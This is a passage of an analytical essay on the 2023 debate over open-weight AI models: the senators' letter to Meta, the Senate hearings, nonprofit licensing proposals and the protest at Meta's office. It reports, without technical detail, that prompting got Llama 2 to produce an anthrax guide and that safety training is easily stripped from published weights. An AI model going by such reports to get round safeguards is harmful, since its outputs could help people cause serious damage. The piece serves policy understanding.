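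Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made a more careful argument to VentureBeat. He said that officials dislike open source because it is harder to control and some companies dislike it because it competes with their products, which makes it "an easy target" for both. His argument does not require the two groups to coordinate, so it is a version of the alliance claim, in which sincere critics are useful to companies that want the same thing.

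Thierer's main concern was intimidation. He called the letter a "nasty gram" with an unstated "or else", and predicted that legislators would press other companies that host open models or do business with their developers. Officials could then restrict open source without passing a law. A letter from a committee chairman who is drafting AI legislation carries such a threat, whatever its wording. But members of Congress also ordinarily get information from companies this way, and Meta went ahead with its plans for its next model. The senators wrote only to Meta and made no demands of the sites where people were sharing the weights.

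Vipul Ved Prakash called the concerns in the senators' letter "typical straw-man concerns". He had a direct interest in the matter because he ran Together, a company behind a project to reproduce LLaMA's training data and build open models from it. Prakash, who had helped create a widely used anti-spam system, gave the example of spammers, who he said would not use language models because they had much cheaper ways to write messages. His expertise makes this a serious objection to the prediction about bulk spam. It is weaker against targeted fraud, where a criminal earns more from each victim and a message written for one person may be worth the extra cost.

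Prakash also compared language models to programming languages, which criminals use to write malicious software and which nobody proposes to restrict. The comparison holds only if a model adds no more to a criminal's abilities than a programming language does. But a model can write a program for someone who has never learned to program.

### Manning's argument about acceptable risk

Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford University's AI laboratory, defended the release without accusing anyone of capture. He told VentureBeat that there were no laws or strong norms about releasing models, and strongly encouraged governments and researchers to develop some. He accepted that people could use LLaMA for disinformation and spam, but did not consider the release "an unacceptable risk".

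Manning said the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had roughly 175 to 512 billion weights, while the largest LLaMA had about 60 billion. Volunteers had already published an open model with 20 billion. He therefore judged LLaMA to be larger and better than what the public had before, but not dramatically so, and well behind the leading closed systems. The senators, by contrast, had called it a "significant increase" in the sophistication of models available to the public.

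One LLaMA model had beaten the far larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how large the advance was. Touvron and colleagues' results support the senators on this point. Manning may still be right about the risk, because a model can improve a great deal on exam questions without becoming much more useful to a criminal.

He also argued that LLaMA had made little difference to the spread of the technology, because others were publishing similar models. A research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates government had just released a model with 40 billion weights, coincidentally named Falcon, which Manning and William Falcon both thought was better than LLaMA. William Falcon asked what the US government could do about that: "Tell the UAE they can't make the model public?"

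This is a good objection to a rule that binds only American companies. It is a weaker defence of any particular release, because every developer can point to the others. Each release can then seem harmless, while together they put steadily stronger models beyond anyone's control. Manning preferred to regulate what people do with a model rather than its availability. That works best against people the authorities can identify, and someone who runs a model privately is harder to identify than a customer of a hosted service.

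### What Altman had told the subcommittee about open source

In his testimony on 16 May, three weeks before the letter, Altman asked the senators to regulate the most powerful models and repeatedly asked them to spare open source, according to a rush transcript of the hearing (Hendrix, 2023). If OpenAI was using the subcommittee against Meta, his testimony would probably show some sign of it, and these requests don't.

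Altman proposed an agency that would license AI development "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Senator Jon Ossoff asked him how a law should define what it covered. Altman said that a new law should not stop innovation by small companies, researchers and open-source projects, which he called "a wonderful part of this ecosystem". He then described two options. The law could cover any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which would be easy to measure, but the threshold would need frequent revision. Or it could cover any model with certain dangerous abilities, which Altman preferred although it would be harder to write into law.

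When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of creating an agency, Altman said, "The regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google," and on the few other companies in the lead. He warned against a burden that OpenAI could handle and a smaller company could not. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) also reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the small number of companies able to train the largest models.

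Altman's licensing scheme would probably not have covered LLaMA. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that it was not meant for "what these models are capable of today" but for much more powerful future systems. LLaMA was roughly comparable to GPT-3, which OpenAI had already surpassed with GPT-4. Altman did not name Meta in his answers about open source, and he did not ask for a ban on publishing weights.

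Altman's proposal could still have hurt open models later, depending on where the line fell. When Ossoff pressed him for an example of a dangerous ability, Altman said he was only offering an opinion, but suggested that a model able to influence a person's behaviour or beliefs would be a good threshold. Read literally, that might have covered models already in use, since Marcus had just told the senators about research in which chatbots changed users' opinions. Altman's other example, a model that could help to create new biological agents, was much narrower. His praise for open source was also mostly for small projects, and Meta was among the largest companies in the world. A future LLaMA could have crossed any threshold based on computing power, and an agency with the power to revoke licences could not have recalled the published weights.

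Altman was also less worried than some senators about a concentrated industry. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for a few companies to dominate AI, Altman said there were "benefits and danger". One benefit was that regulators would have fewer leading developers to watch. This view suited the head of a leading developer, though he may have been sincere.

Others at the hearing raised the risk of capture without prompting from Meta's defenders. Marcus, who supported a new agency, told Welch that regulatory capture was an "obvious peril", because costly rules could keep out small companies and achieve nothing else. Blumenthal warned about rules that "enable the big guys to get bigger". The large companies also disagreed with one another. Christina Montgomery of IBM resisted a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, a position closer to Manning's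 than to Altman's.

Altman's public testimony therefore counts against the idea that OpenAI used the May hearing to seek limits on models like LLaMA. It is weaker evidence about what the company wanted from the senators in private. It also doesn't settle whether a licensing law would have favoured closed models, which could have happened even if Altman sincerely wanted to protect open source.

### The hearing of 25 July

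The subcommittee met again on 25 July, a week after Meta released Llama 2. Its three witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and two academics, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Only Amodei ran a closed lab. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), all three urged caution about open models, and Bengio made the firmest proposal.

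Early in the hearing, in answer to a question about elections, Bengio said he was concerned that once a company had published a large model, anybody could cheaply tune it to behave like an internet troll. He did not know how to fix this, but when Blumenthal asked for solutions, he suggested that "one immediate fix is to avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models". He said governments could act on this because very few companies could build such models.

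Near the end, Blumenthal turned to open source. He said that openness had advantages and that the issue was complicated, then recalled the letter to Meta. He said the company had released the first LLaMA "with not much consideration of risk" and had documented its safety work more fully for the second version, but that its business decisions might still be driving its agenda.

Bengio replied that he had been a "staunch advocate of open source" throughout his career and that only a tiny minority of open-source code could be dangerous. Publishing that code, he said, gave every bad actor access to it, and those people would need less expertise as models improved. He thought companies probably disagreed about which systems were dangerous, so he wanted the government to define them, keep the definition up to date and ensure that future models were evaluated before release. He repeated a question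 from his colleague Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, about whether anyone would allow open source for nuclear bombs if bombs were software. He also wanted universities to set up ethics boards for AI research, since a wealthy criminal could take a university's code and train something dangerous with it.

Amodei said he strongly shared Bengio's view, but he was more lenient about the models then available. He thought the benefits of small and medium-sized open models might outweigh their drawbacks. He said "the risks are relatively limited" for the open models released by then, and he was "not sure" he objected to them. He was worried about the next few years, and had estimated earlier in the hearing that within two to three years AI systems might be able to guide many more people through making biological weapons. Like the senators, he stressed that a developer loses control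 of a model once it publishes the weights. He wanted advocates of open release to find ways to make a model's safeguards harder to remove.

He also objected to calling what Meta was doing "open source". The phrase normally brought to mind small developers working quickly, he said, whereas these models came from much larger companies that spent tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training. He thought those companies should have different obligations. The distinction is reasonable, since the danger he described comes from very capable models, which only rich organisations could then train. It would also have put heavier obligations on Meta while sparing the hobbyists and researchers who might otherwise have objected.

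Russell agreed with both of them and added that investigators should be able to trace a harmful output back to the model that produced it. He also said open-source developers needed to consider whether they should be legally liable for releasing things that were "ripe for misuse". If a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer built a bomb, he said, nobody would accept a warning on the packet as an excuse.

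Earlier, Russell had proposed that the government force companies to recall AI systems that broke certain rules, for instance by helping terrorists build biological weapons. Amodei also supported some way to recall or modify models that turned out to be unsafe. Nobody can recall published weights, so this was a real instance of the effect claim. But the proposal came first from Russell, an academic who said his aim was to make companies understand their own systems, and he would have applied it to Anthropic and OpenAI as well.

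The hearing is stronger evidence of the witnesses' own views than of opinion among researchers. Nobody on the panel made the case for publishing the weights of large models, although Manning and others had done so in the press a few weeks earlier, and no one from Meta testified. Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, praised the "bipartisan unanimity" about the need for federal guidance. But he also warned the witnesses that agencies often "become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate", and wanted to let private citizens sue AI companies as a check on this. Hawley, who pressed Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, said his nightmare was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI.

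The next day, Senator Blumenthal's office summarised the exchange about open source in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*. The summary quoted Amodei's warning about "a very dangerous path" and his point that a developer no longer controls a model once it is published, but left out his view that the open models released so far posed limited risks.

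## What did nonprofit groups ask for in 2023?

The nonprofit groups that criticised open weights in 2023 mostly wanted rules for future models, not for LLaMA. Three of them published detailed proposals, and none of the three asked governments to ban open-weight models. The Future of Life Institute first wanted help with tracing leaks, and later wanted regulators to be able to stop companies from publishing the weights of highly capable models. The Center for AI Policy proposed licences for models only slightly better than Llama 2. Researchers led by the Centre for the Governance of AI thought some future models would be too dangerous to publish, but did not say exactly which. Other nonprofits supported open models. Mozilla campaigned against tight control of AI models, and EleutherAI published its own.

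### The Future of Life Institute

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. A pause would have mainly affected the closed labs, which were closest to building such systems. The proposal also had support from Emad Mostaque, the chief executive of Stability AI, which released open models.

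Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which made seven recommendations to governments. One concerned leaks. The institute cited the LLaMA leak as evidence that this was "not a theoretical concern", and noted that Meta had still not found out who was responsible. It asked governments to make developers watermark their models, either by hiding information in the weights or by training the model to respond to certain inputs in a recognisable way. The request covered AI models in general, with no minimum size or ability.

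The watermarking proposal was modest, and it would have helped Meta. A watermark lets a company take legal action against a leaker, but it does not recover the leaked copies. It also identifies the leaker only if each person's copy has a different mark, a condition the institute did not mention. The rule would hardly have affected open release, because a developer that gives its weights to everybody has no leaker to catch.

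Two of the institute's other recommendations could have affected Meta much more. The institute wanted independent auditors to certify general-purpose models before deployment. It also wanted developers of such models to be strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Where somebody else had deployed the model, the developer would share liability if it had "explicitly or implicitly authorized" the use. A court might find that a company had authorised almost any use by publishing its weights, or it might decide that the licence ruled out criminal uses. Either way, a company that had published its weights, unlike one that hosts its model, could not reduce its risk of a lawsuit by cutting off a dangerous customer. This is an example of the effect claim, that the rules would favour closed labs whatever anyone intended.

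The institute also asked governments to make access to large amounts of computing power depend on a risk assessment. For a detailed plan to monitor computing power, it referred readers to a submission that several Anthropic employees had helped to write. People at Anthropic, a closed lab, therefore wanted something similar, although the rule would have applied to their own company's training runs.

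By October the institute was asking for limits on publishing model weights. Its president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, proposed in a statement to a Senate forum on innovation that highly capable general-purpose systems should need an independent audit and a licence before deployment (*Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, 2023). The auditors would assess the risk of publishing the weights, which he called "an irreversible act", and the licence could restrict who had access to them. The developer would have to prove that the system was suitable for release. Tegmark did not give a numerical threshold for "highly capable", so it is unclear whether Llama 2 would have needed a licence.

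His statement was much harsher on the closed labs than on Meta, which he did not name. He distinguished narrow AI systems and controllable general-purpose ones from "uncontrollable" systems that far exceed human abilities, and wrote that leading AI companies' stated goal was to build the uncontrollable kind. He wanted the government to refuse licences for such systems until it was certain that safeguards were adequate. A closed lab would seem to have little reason to pay someone to ask the Senate to forbid its main project.

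Tegmark did use the labs' own warnings as evidence. He quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had said the bad outcome was "lights out for all of us", and a statement on extinction risk that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had endorsed. If the labs had exaggerated the danger, as the origin claim holds, Tegmark was repeating the exaggeration. But in April the institute had also cited a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI experts, in which nearly half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad.

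### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy was a new organisation in Washington that wrote and promoted legislation. It wanted strict liability for severe harms and a federal authority that would monitor specialised computer hardware and license the development of the most advanced models. In 2023 it announced its plans on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss the risks of AI, and readers questioned its staff about which models would need a licence.

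A model would have needed a licence if it crossed any one of several thresholds, such as scoring 70 per cent on the 57-subject exam that Meta had used to test LLaMA. A representative said that Llama 2, then the best open model, scored 68.9 per cent, and that the organisation had deliberately set the threshold just above it. The representative saw little point in regulating weaker models, because anyone could use Llama 2 instead. The representative thought that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe, but wanted the government to have authority well before one could.

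The representative wrote that releasing models at the current frontier was dangerous, and that the line was meant to stop open models from advancing further, since nobody could take back the ones already released. Closed models, including GPT-4, would also have needed licences. But a licence to run a model on a company's own servers is easier to justify than a licence to give it away, so the burden would probably have been heavier for open models.

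Several readers thought the organisation was wrong to claim that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. They pointed out that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 already scored above the 70 per cent threshold, and that another threshold, a trillion tokens of training data, would cover most of the LLaMA models and many other open ones. One reader found 3,276 results for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face and argued that the government would gain the power to block any of them.

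The representative conceded some points. The organisation dropped the token threshold for the time being and promised to exempt existing open models. It also planned a lighter tier, in which developers would only have to report what they were doing, and a fast-track exemption for models that clearly posed no danger. It now said regulation would apply to a few leading companies "and people working with their models". It still said the rules would not cover most AI development, such as image recognition and weather forecasting.

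A harder problem was how the limit would change over time. One reader supposed that training methods would become twice as efficient every year. After ten years they would be about a thousand times as efficient, and a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations would produce roughly what 10<sup>27</sup> produced at the start. If the larger run was dangerous at the start, the government would have to lower its limit a thousandfold, and would end up regulating most people who work with such models. The organisation accepted that an agency would need to keep adjusting the definition, but that would give the agency great discretion.

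Another reader predicted that an agency with thousands of harmless models to approve would either become a nuisance that everyone wanted to abolish or start approving everything. This is a good objection to a low licensing threshold, though not to licensing itself. An agency that reviewed only a handful of the strongest models could examine each one properly, but it would deal constantly with the same few companies, which is a common route to capture.

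In October, the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) endorsed the two senators' plan to license sophisticated models such as GPT-4. It said the licensing body should examine which parts of a model a developer intended to share, with whom, and how the developer would prevent unauthorised access, and suggested using the questions in the senators' letter to Meta. It also proposed letting victims sue the developer if a criminal who had misused a model could not pay, and imposing strict liability for AI models that caused more than $100 million in damage.

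The organisation opened its endorsement by quoting Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who called the framework "a strong and positive step". This fits the alliance claim, since Microsoft was backing OpenAI and the critics themselves used Microsoft's approval to help persuade Congress. The evidence is limited because Microsoft was also Meta's partner for Llama 2, and its general praise for the framework did not commit it to a threshold just above that model.

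### The Centre for the Governance of AI

The most detailed case against publishing some models came from 22 authors led by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that open release had so far done much more good than harm, but they expected this to change for some models "likely to be developed in the near future". Not every author endorsed every claim in the paper.

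Their argument concerned models that perform well across a wide range of mental tasks, often as well as people or better. They worried that such models could cause extreme harm, for instance by helping criminals make biological weapons or attack a country's infrastructure. They thought existing models were arguably not yet that capable, so their argument did not apply to LLaMA or Llama 2.

They also explained why the usual defence of open-source software might fail for these models. When a program's code is public, outsiders can find faults and the developers can usually release a fix, so openness helps defenders more than attackers. With an AI model, finding the cause of dangerous behaviour takes a lot of time and money, and there may be no simple fix. If the developer does produce a safer version, criminals have a reason to keep the old one, and they might fine-tune it to have new dangerous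 skills.

Seger and colleagues acknowledged that the safety of closed models is also difficult to verify, but argued that publication makes the problem worse because people can alter the model in ways its developer never tested. They therefore wanted developers to assess what a model might do after someone modified it, as well as what it did at release.

They proposed other ways to get the benefits of open release. Under staged release, a developer gives access to more people gradually, so that people can find problems before everyone has the model. Under structured access, researchers and auditors get the access they need while the developer keeps control of the weights. They also suggested secure collaborations between organisations and democratic oversight of decisions about AI, so that developers would not make all the important choices alone.

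Seger and colleagues admitted that these alternatives had shortcomings. Structured access could give university researchers most of what they need to test a model, but it would not help a hospital that wants to keep its patient records in-house. Democratic oversight might make a closed lab more accountable, but customers would still depend on the lab.

"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" recommended that developers, standards bodies and open-source communities agree on detailed standards for releasing each part of a model. It also called on governments to enforce safety measures through liability, licences or fines when the stakes were high enough, after a study of the measures' costs and legal feasibility. It added that a model too risky to publish at first might become safe to publish once society had better defences. These requests are much less definite than a call to license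 any model that beats Llama 2.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also concentrated on the strongest models. Its *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (2023), sent to the White House in July, recommended risk assessments and evaluations around the release of "frontier" systems.

### Harris and Zuckerberg at the Senate's closed forum

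On 13 September 2023 Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, challenged Mark Zuckerberg over Llama 2 at the first of nine private "AI Insight Forums" organised by Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer. According to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), 22 invited speakers and more than 65 senators attended, and the senators were not allowed to ask questions. Journalists could not attend. Senator Josh Hawley called it "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age", according to *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (Confino, 2023).

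Most of what is known about the argument comes from two senators and another person familiar with the meeting, who spoke to reporters anonymously. According to them, Harris said his engineers had tested Llama 2 and that, after some prompting, it had produced a detailed guide to making anthrax as a weapon. The two senators recalled Zuckerberg replying that anyone could find such a guide on YouTube. Harris answered that YouTube did not offer such guides, and that the model's instructions would be more detailed anyway. One senator called this one of the few surprising moments of the day, but the forum then moved on to the next speaker.

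Harris's organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, has confirmed part of this. The summary of its podcast episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023) mentions what it felt like to criticise Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg, but does not mention anthrax. Meta declined to comment on the exchange.

None of these accounts includes the engineers' prompts, the model's answer, or a biologist's assessment of that answer. They also omit whether the engineers used the version that Meta had tuned to refuse dangerous requests, and whether they had altered it. Without these details, nobody outside the test can tell whether the instructions would have worked, because a model can write confident and frightening instructions that are wrong.

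There is some reason to doubt that Llama 2 could have given real help. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic had stronger models, had testified in July that this danger would arise in the next few years. Seger and colleagues were similarly cautious about existing models. Harris may still have had a sound point about Meta's safeguards, since a model that will discuss anthrax after a little prompting does not reliably refuse dangerous requests.

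If the senators remembered it correctly, Zuckerberg's reply about YouTube was a sensible kind of argument, because the danger depends on what a model adds to what people can already find. But the argument needs evidence that the same information was available and as easy to use, and no account suggests that Zuckerberg offered any. Neither man's reported argument shows how open weights changed the danger. A hosted chatbot can give dangerous answers too, although its owner can correct it for every user after a test like Harris's.

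Zuckerberg's prepared opening remarks, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), are a better guide to his considered position. In them, he said that Meta's people were "not zealots" about openness and that closed models were good too. He wanted American companies to set the world's technical standard, and noted that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi. He argued that open-source software is generally safer because more people can look for faults, and that openness gives smaller businesses a fairer chance.

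Zuckerberg also listed Meta's safeguards, which included choosing the training data, testing the model for dangerous behaviour, and working with cloud companies to add filters to the systems that "most people will actually use". Someone who ran the model at home would not have those filters. Careful choice of training data would still limit what the model could tell them, because a model cannot easily repeat details it has never seen, but he did not say what Meta had left out.

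Zuckerberg closed by saying that Meta would reconsider its approach if AI systems came close to superintelligence, so he accepted that some models might be too powerful to publish. He disagreed with Seger and colleagues largely about when that would happen. They expected it much sooner and wanted to withhold models that could help with catastrophic crimes, even if those models were far from superintelligent.

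### Nonprofits that defended open weights

Later in 2023, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox web browser, published an open letter defending openness in AI. According to Miller, more than 1,700 people signed it, including the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and employees of Meta, Hugging Face and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The letter described the idea that tight control of AI models was the only way to protect society as "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

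The letter rejects a stronger claim than most of the other nonprofits were making. Seger and colleagues did not think closed models were the only path to safety, and they expected most open release to remain beneficial. The letter is more relevant to anyone who wanted to limit open models while leaving the closed labs alone, but neither the Future of Life Institute nor the Center for AI Policy proposed that.

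Mark Surman of Mozilla told Miller that open source makes systems more secure because many people look for problems and try to fix them. He accepted that AI might pose security risks in future, but called the link between those risks and open source a "red herring". His argument works well for accidental faults, since honest users want the repaired version, but it is less convincing for deliberate misuse, where the person running the model does not want the repair. Surman's view also has a political side, since closed models leave a few companies to decide what everyone else may examine.

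EleutherAI defended open models mainly by producing them. Its director, Stella Biderman, did not disagree with the critics on everything. She had condemned the LLaMA leak in March, and in September Seger and colleagues thanked her for comments on their paper, though she may not have agreed with it. She and Tegmark both attended Schumer's innovation forum on 24 October, which discussed, among other topics, how to balance national security against the opportunities of open-source AI.

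Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a nonprofit think tank, told Miller that participants at another of the forums, on 6 December, had discussed whether alarm about AI was sincere or an attempt at regulatory capture, a way for companies to win favourable rules. Others said that the participants quickly rejected the capture theory, but their reaction proves little because representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the speakers. Stuart Russell raised the opposite suspicion. Schumer had asked everyone to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and Russell observed that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter.

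## What was the protest outside Meta's office about?

On Friday 29 September 2023, protesters gathered outside Meta's office at 250 Howard Street in San Francisco to ask the company to stop publishing the weights of its AI models. Ten weeks earlier Meta had released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download, and it intended to publish later models too. The protesters worried mostly about those later models. They expected that if Meta kept its policy, it would eventually publish one that could help people do serious harm, and would be unable to take it back.

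Holly Elmore, who had previously worked at the think tank Rethink Priorities, organised the protest. She announced it ten days beforehand on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many members of both forums share her concern that advanced AI could threaten human survival, but her readers disagreed about whether she was right to call Llama 2 unsafe and whether Meta was the right company to protest against.

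### The event and its demands

Elmore (2023), in *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, demanded that Meta stop the "irreversible proliferation" of model weights, take AI risks seriously, and take responsibility for harms that its AIs caused. Only the first demand named a specific action. It had no threshold, so read literally it covered weak models as well as strong ones. Elmore did not explain whether taking responsibility meant compensating victims, accepting legal liability or something else.

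Meta could have met all three demands without any new law, but Elmore also wanted regulation. In the press notice, which the computing news site insideHPC published as *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), she called for governments to regulate AI "like we regulate pharmaceuticals or airplanes", so that developers would have to make a model safe before releasing it. Such a rule would have applied to closed labs too, since they also offered new models to the public. But closed labs could have complied more easily if approval depended on being able to withdraw a model later.

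Elmore described the event as "peaceful and conversational" and set it for four in the afternoon so that protesters could talk to employees as they left work. One reader of her announcement warned that employees might avoid the protesters. When people protested outside a firm where he used to work, he said, managers suggested that staff leave by a side door, and he did. It is not clear how many Meta employees stopped to talk.

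According to DailyAI, an AI news site, one banner read "Don't open source doomsday". The protesters had also built a website that quoted Mark Zuckerberg playing down the dangers of open release.

There does not appear to be a sourced figure for attendance. DailyAI reported only that "a group of protestors" had rallied. Before the protest, Elmore wrote in the comments on her Effective Altruism Forum announcement that "even 12 or less" would be a success if the organisers learned from the event and attracted media attention. She pointed out that PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, had appeared in Wired and the Guardian although fewer than ten people had attended each of its protests. PauseAI lists the Meta protest among its past events but marks it "not officially PauseAI".

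By Elmore's standard the protest did well. IEEE Spectrum covered it the following week under a headline that quoted the phrase "irreversible proliferation", according to beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*. Elmore later said that the coverage had been good and had mostly come in the two weeks after the event. She said the protest cost around $2,000, not counting her salary. Another forum user replied that the protesters had contributed most of the resources by giving up their time.

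Press coverage is a limited measure of the protest's success. IEEE Spectrum and DailyAI both presented the protesters' case alongside the view that trust in AI requires openness, so a reader could have come away with either opinion.

### The argument about irreversible proliferation

The protesters first argued that safety training is weak protection once a model's weights are public. *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1*, from the Center for AI Policy, notes that researchers have found people can remove this training easily and cheaply. The protesters concluded that a developer could not make a published model safe through such training alone.

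They then argued that a company cannot correct a mistake after publishing a model's weights because, as Elmore wrote in the press notice, it cannot recall them "even if it becomes clear the model is unsafe". The company therefore has to judge the danger correctly before release, both from the version it tested and from anything people might later do to the model.

The protesters expected such mistakes to become more serious. They noted that developers were increasingly building language models into agents, programs that carry out tasks without a person directing each step. In the press notice they also cited research in which language models helped with phishing, cyberattacks, dangerous chemicals and planning biological attacks. This research concerned language models in general, so it did not show that Llama 2 was especially dangerous or that publishing its weights had increased the risk.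 DailyAI quoted Elmore as calling the release of weights a dangerous policy that would become more dangerous as models became more powerful.

A release is not wrong just because it is irreversible. Nobody can recall a published book either, and this rarely matters because most books do no harm. Irreversibility matters for a model only if there is a reasonable chance that the model will prove dangerous after its developer has judged it safe. People who agree that published weights can't be recalled can therefore still disagree about whether to publish them, depending on how soon they expect dangerous models and how much they trust tests to detect the danger.

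Matthew Barnett, who planned to attend the protest, did not think the existing Llama models were dangerous, and was "vaguely against" trying to stop AI development at that point. But he thought that if Meta kept publishing its models, terrorists would eventually be able to use one to do enormous damage. He believed a single biological attack would probably outweigh all the good that Meta's releases had done.

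Gerald Monroe, another participant in the forum discussion, doubted that a language model could give a terrorist this kind of help. He argued that models learn from text, while laboratory work depends on sight, touch and practical skill. He suspected that a model without training data from real laboratories would be no more useful to a terrorist than Google. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that any sufficiently large language model will teach people to make weapons. But it relied on Meta leaving such data out, and anyone with the weights could add it by fine-tuning. A terrorist group probably could not collect the data itself, but it might use a version that a biologist had trained for honest research.

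The protesters also objected to the views of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. By their account, he was not worried about bad actors having powerful AI, even AI that surpassed human abilities, because good people's AI would defeat it. Elmore compared this to a "Wild West where my good AI fights your bad AI".

LeCun's argument, as his opponents reported it, is stronger for crimes such as email fraud than for crimes such as biological attacks. An email company with a good model can block most of a fraudster's messages, and it does not matter much if a few get through. An attacker who releases a dangerous disease needs to succeed only once, and a defender with an equally good model would still need time to make and distribute a vaccine.

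### The correction about base models

In her announcement, Elmore wrote that because Meta had published the weights, people could remove any safety measures. A reader of the LessWrong version thought it was misleading to talk only about removal, because Meta had also published base versions of Llama 2, which had no safety training to remove.

Elmore replied that she had not realised this. She had taken her wording from the research on removing safety training, and she promised to add, where she could, that releasing the base model was also bad. The press notice includes both points.

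The correction strengthens the protesters' case, because it means Meta's safety training matters even less. A criminal who wanted a model that did not refuse could download one. But it also shows that the organiser of a protest about Llama 2 had misunderstood what Meta had released, which could have embarrassed her if a journalist had noticed first.

Another reader thought the fine-tuned models were still more dangerous because they are easier to direct to a particular goal. A criminal using a base model has to write a suitable opening for it to continue, but he can simply ask a fine-tuned model for help once somebody has removed its refusals. So the protesters' original point still mattered after the correction.

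### Were existing models "unsafe"?

In the announcement, Elmore called Meta's leading models "fundamentally unsafe". Richard Ngo, who then worked on AI governance at OpenAI, objected that existing models were nowhere near as dangerous as what most people in AI safety feared. He expected the Llama models released so far to do more good than harm "by a significant margin". He suggested that the protesters criticise Meta's policy of publishing weights because of what future models might do, rather than criticise its past releases.

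Elmore disagreed. She thought that existing models were unsafe because of how people could already use them, and that future ones would be worse. Ngo answered that she was using "unsafe" for two very different claims. He warned that if campaigners called Llama 2 unsafe and it did little harm, people might distrust them in five or ten years when they proposed laws against much greater dangers.

Ngo's comment received more votes from readers than the announcement did. It is relevant to the capture charge because one would not expect an OpenAI employee to defend the existing Llama models in public if OpenAI's staff had wanted the protest to turn people against Llama. But Ngo was one person writing on a forum, and he agreed with the protesters that publishing more capable models in future would be a serious concern.

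Tyler Johnston, who had worked on animal advocacy campaigns, defended Elmore's wording. He doubted that most of the public would notice the difference between calling a company's models unsafe and calling its policy unsafe. In his experience, protests with vague messages had helped win quite precise policies, because campaigners could work out the details later in negotiations with companies or legislators. He also thought that leaving out the harms of current models might lead journalists to accuse the protesters of ignoring real problems.

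Simeon Campos argued more broadly that some exaggeration was acceptable if a more moderate group and a serious debate about the facts existed alongside the protesters. He knew of no social movement that had made only carefully measured claims, and guessed that alarmism had helped the climate movement succeed, although it had left many people with mistaken beliefs. Greg Colbourn similarly argued that climate protesters had not damaged the reputation of climate scientists.

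These replies are better at addressing whether exaggeration works than whether Elmore's claim was true. They also overlook that climate scientists had decades of measurements to rely on if a protester overstated something, whereas people worried about AI in 2023 were mostly making predictions. That made Ngo's concern about credibility more serious for the AI movement.

In the press notice, Peter Park, a researcher at MIT and director of the campaign group StakeOut.AI, cited fake pornography, hateful content and graphic violence that people had already made with widely released AI models. He blamed these harms on released models in general. His claim about Llama 2 was a prediction that it and its successors would probably help criminals and hostile governments commit fraud and spread propaganda.

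A LessWrong user asked whether the protest was about offensive chatbots or a superintelligence that would destroy humanity. Elmore replied that stopping irreversible proliferation could help with almost all AI harms, but that her own "motivating concern" was existential risk, meaning a danger to humanity's survival. Her motivation was not clear from the three demands alone.

### Was Meta the wrong target?

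A forum user called Prometheus thought that Meta did not yet deserve a protest. In his view, the other three major AI companies talked about safety while recklessly trying to build AI far beyond human ability as fast as possible. He thought Meta dismissed safety concerns but did not share that goal, and that it was behind its rivals and moving more slowly. He suspected that people in effective altruism criticised Meta more because the other companies had recruited from the movement and drawn on its resources.

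The objection assumes that the main danger is a company losing control of the most advanced system. On that view, the leading developers matter most, and in 2023 those were the closed labs. For someone who mostly fears misuse, a weaker model that anybody can alter may be more dangerous than a stronger one that its owner supervises. Elmore was worried about humanity's survival, so Prometheus's objection was especially hard for her to answer.

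Two readers of the LessWrong announcement doubted that Meta's releases were harmful overall. One argued that Meta's models were behind the leading ones, that access to them helped safety researchers, and that spreading power over AI among several groups might be safer. The other listed arguments on both sides and considered it a benefit that open models reduced the income of labs such as OpenAI and Google by giving customers a free alternative.

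This point about income is awkward for the protesters. If the closed labs were building the most dangerous systems and needed customers' money to do it, competition from Meta's free models would slow them down, and a successful protest would remove that competition. This is a version of the effect claim, because it would be true even if the protesters disliked the closed labs. DailyAI similarly wrote that open models threaten the market on which OpenAI and Microsoft depend.

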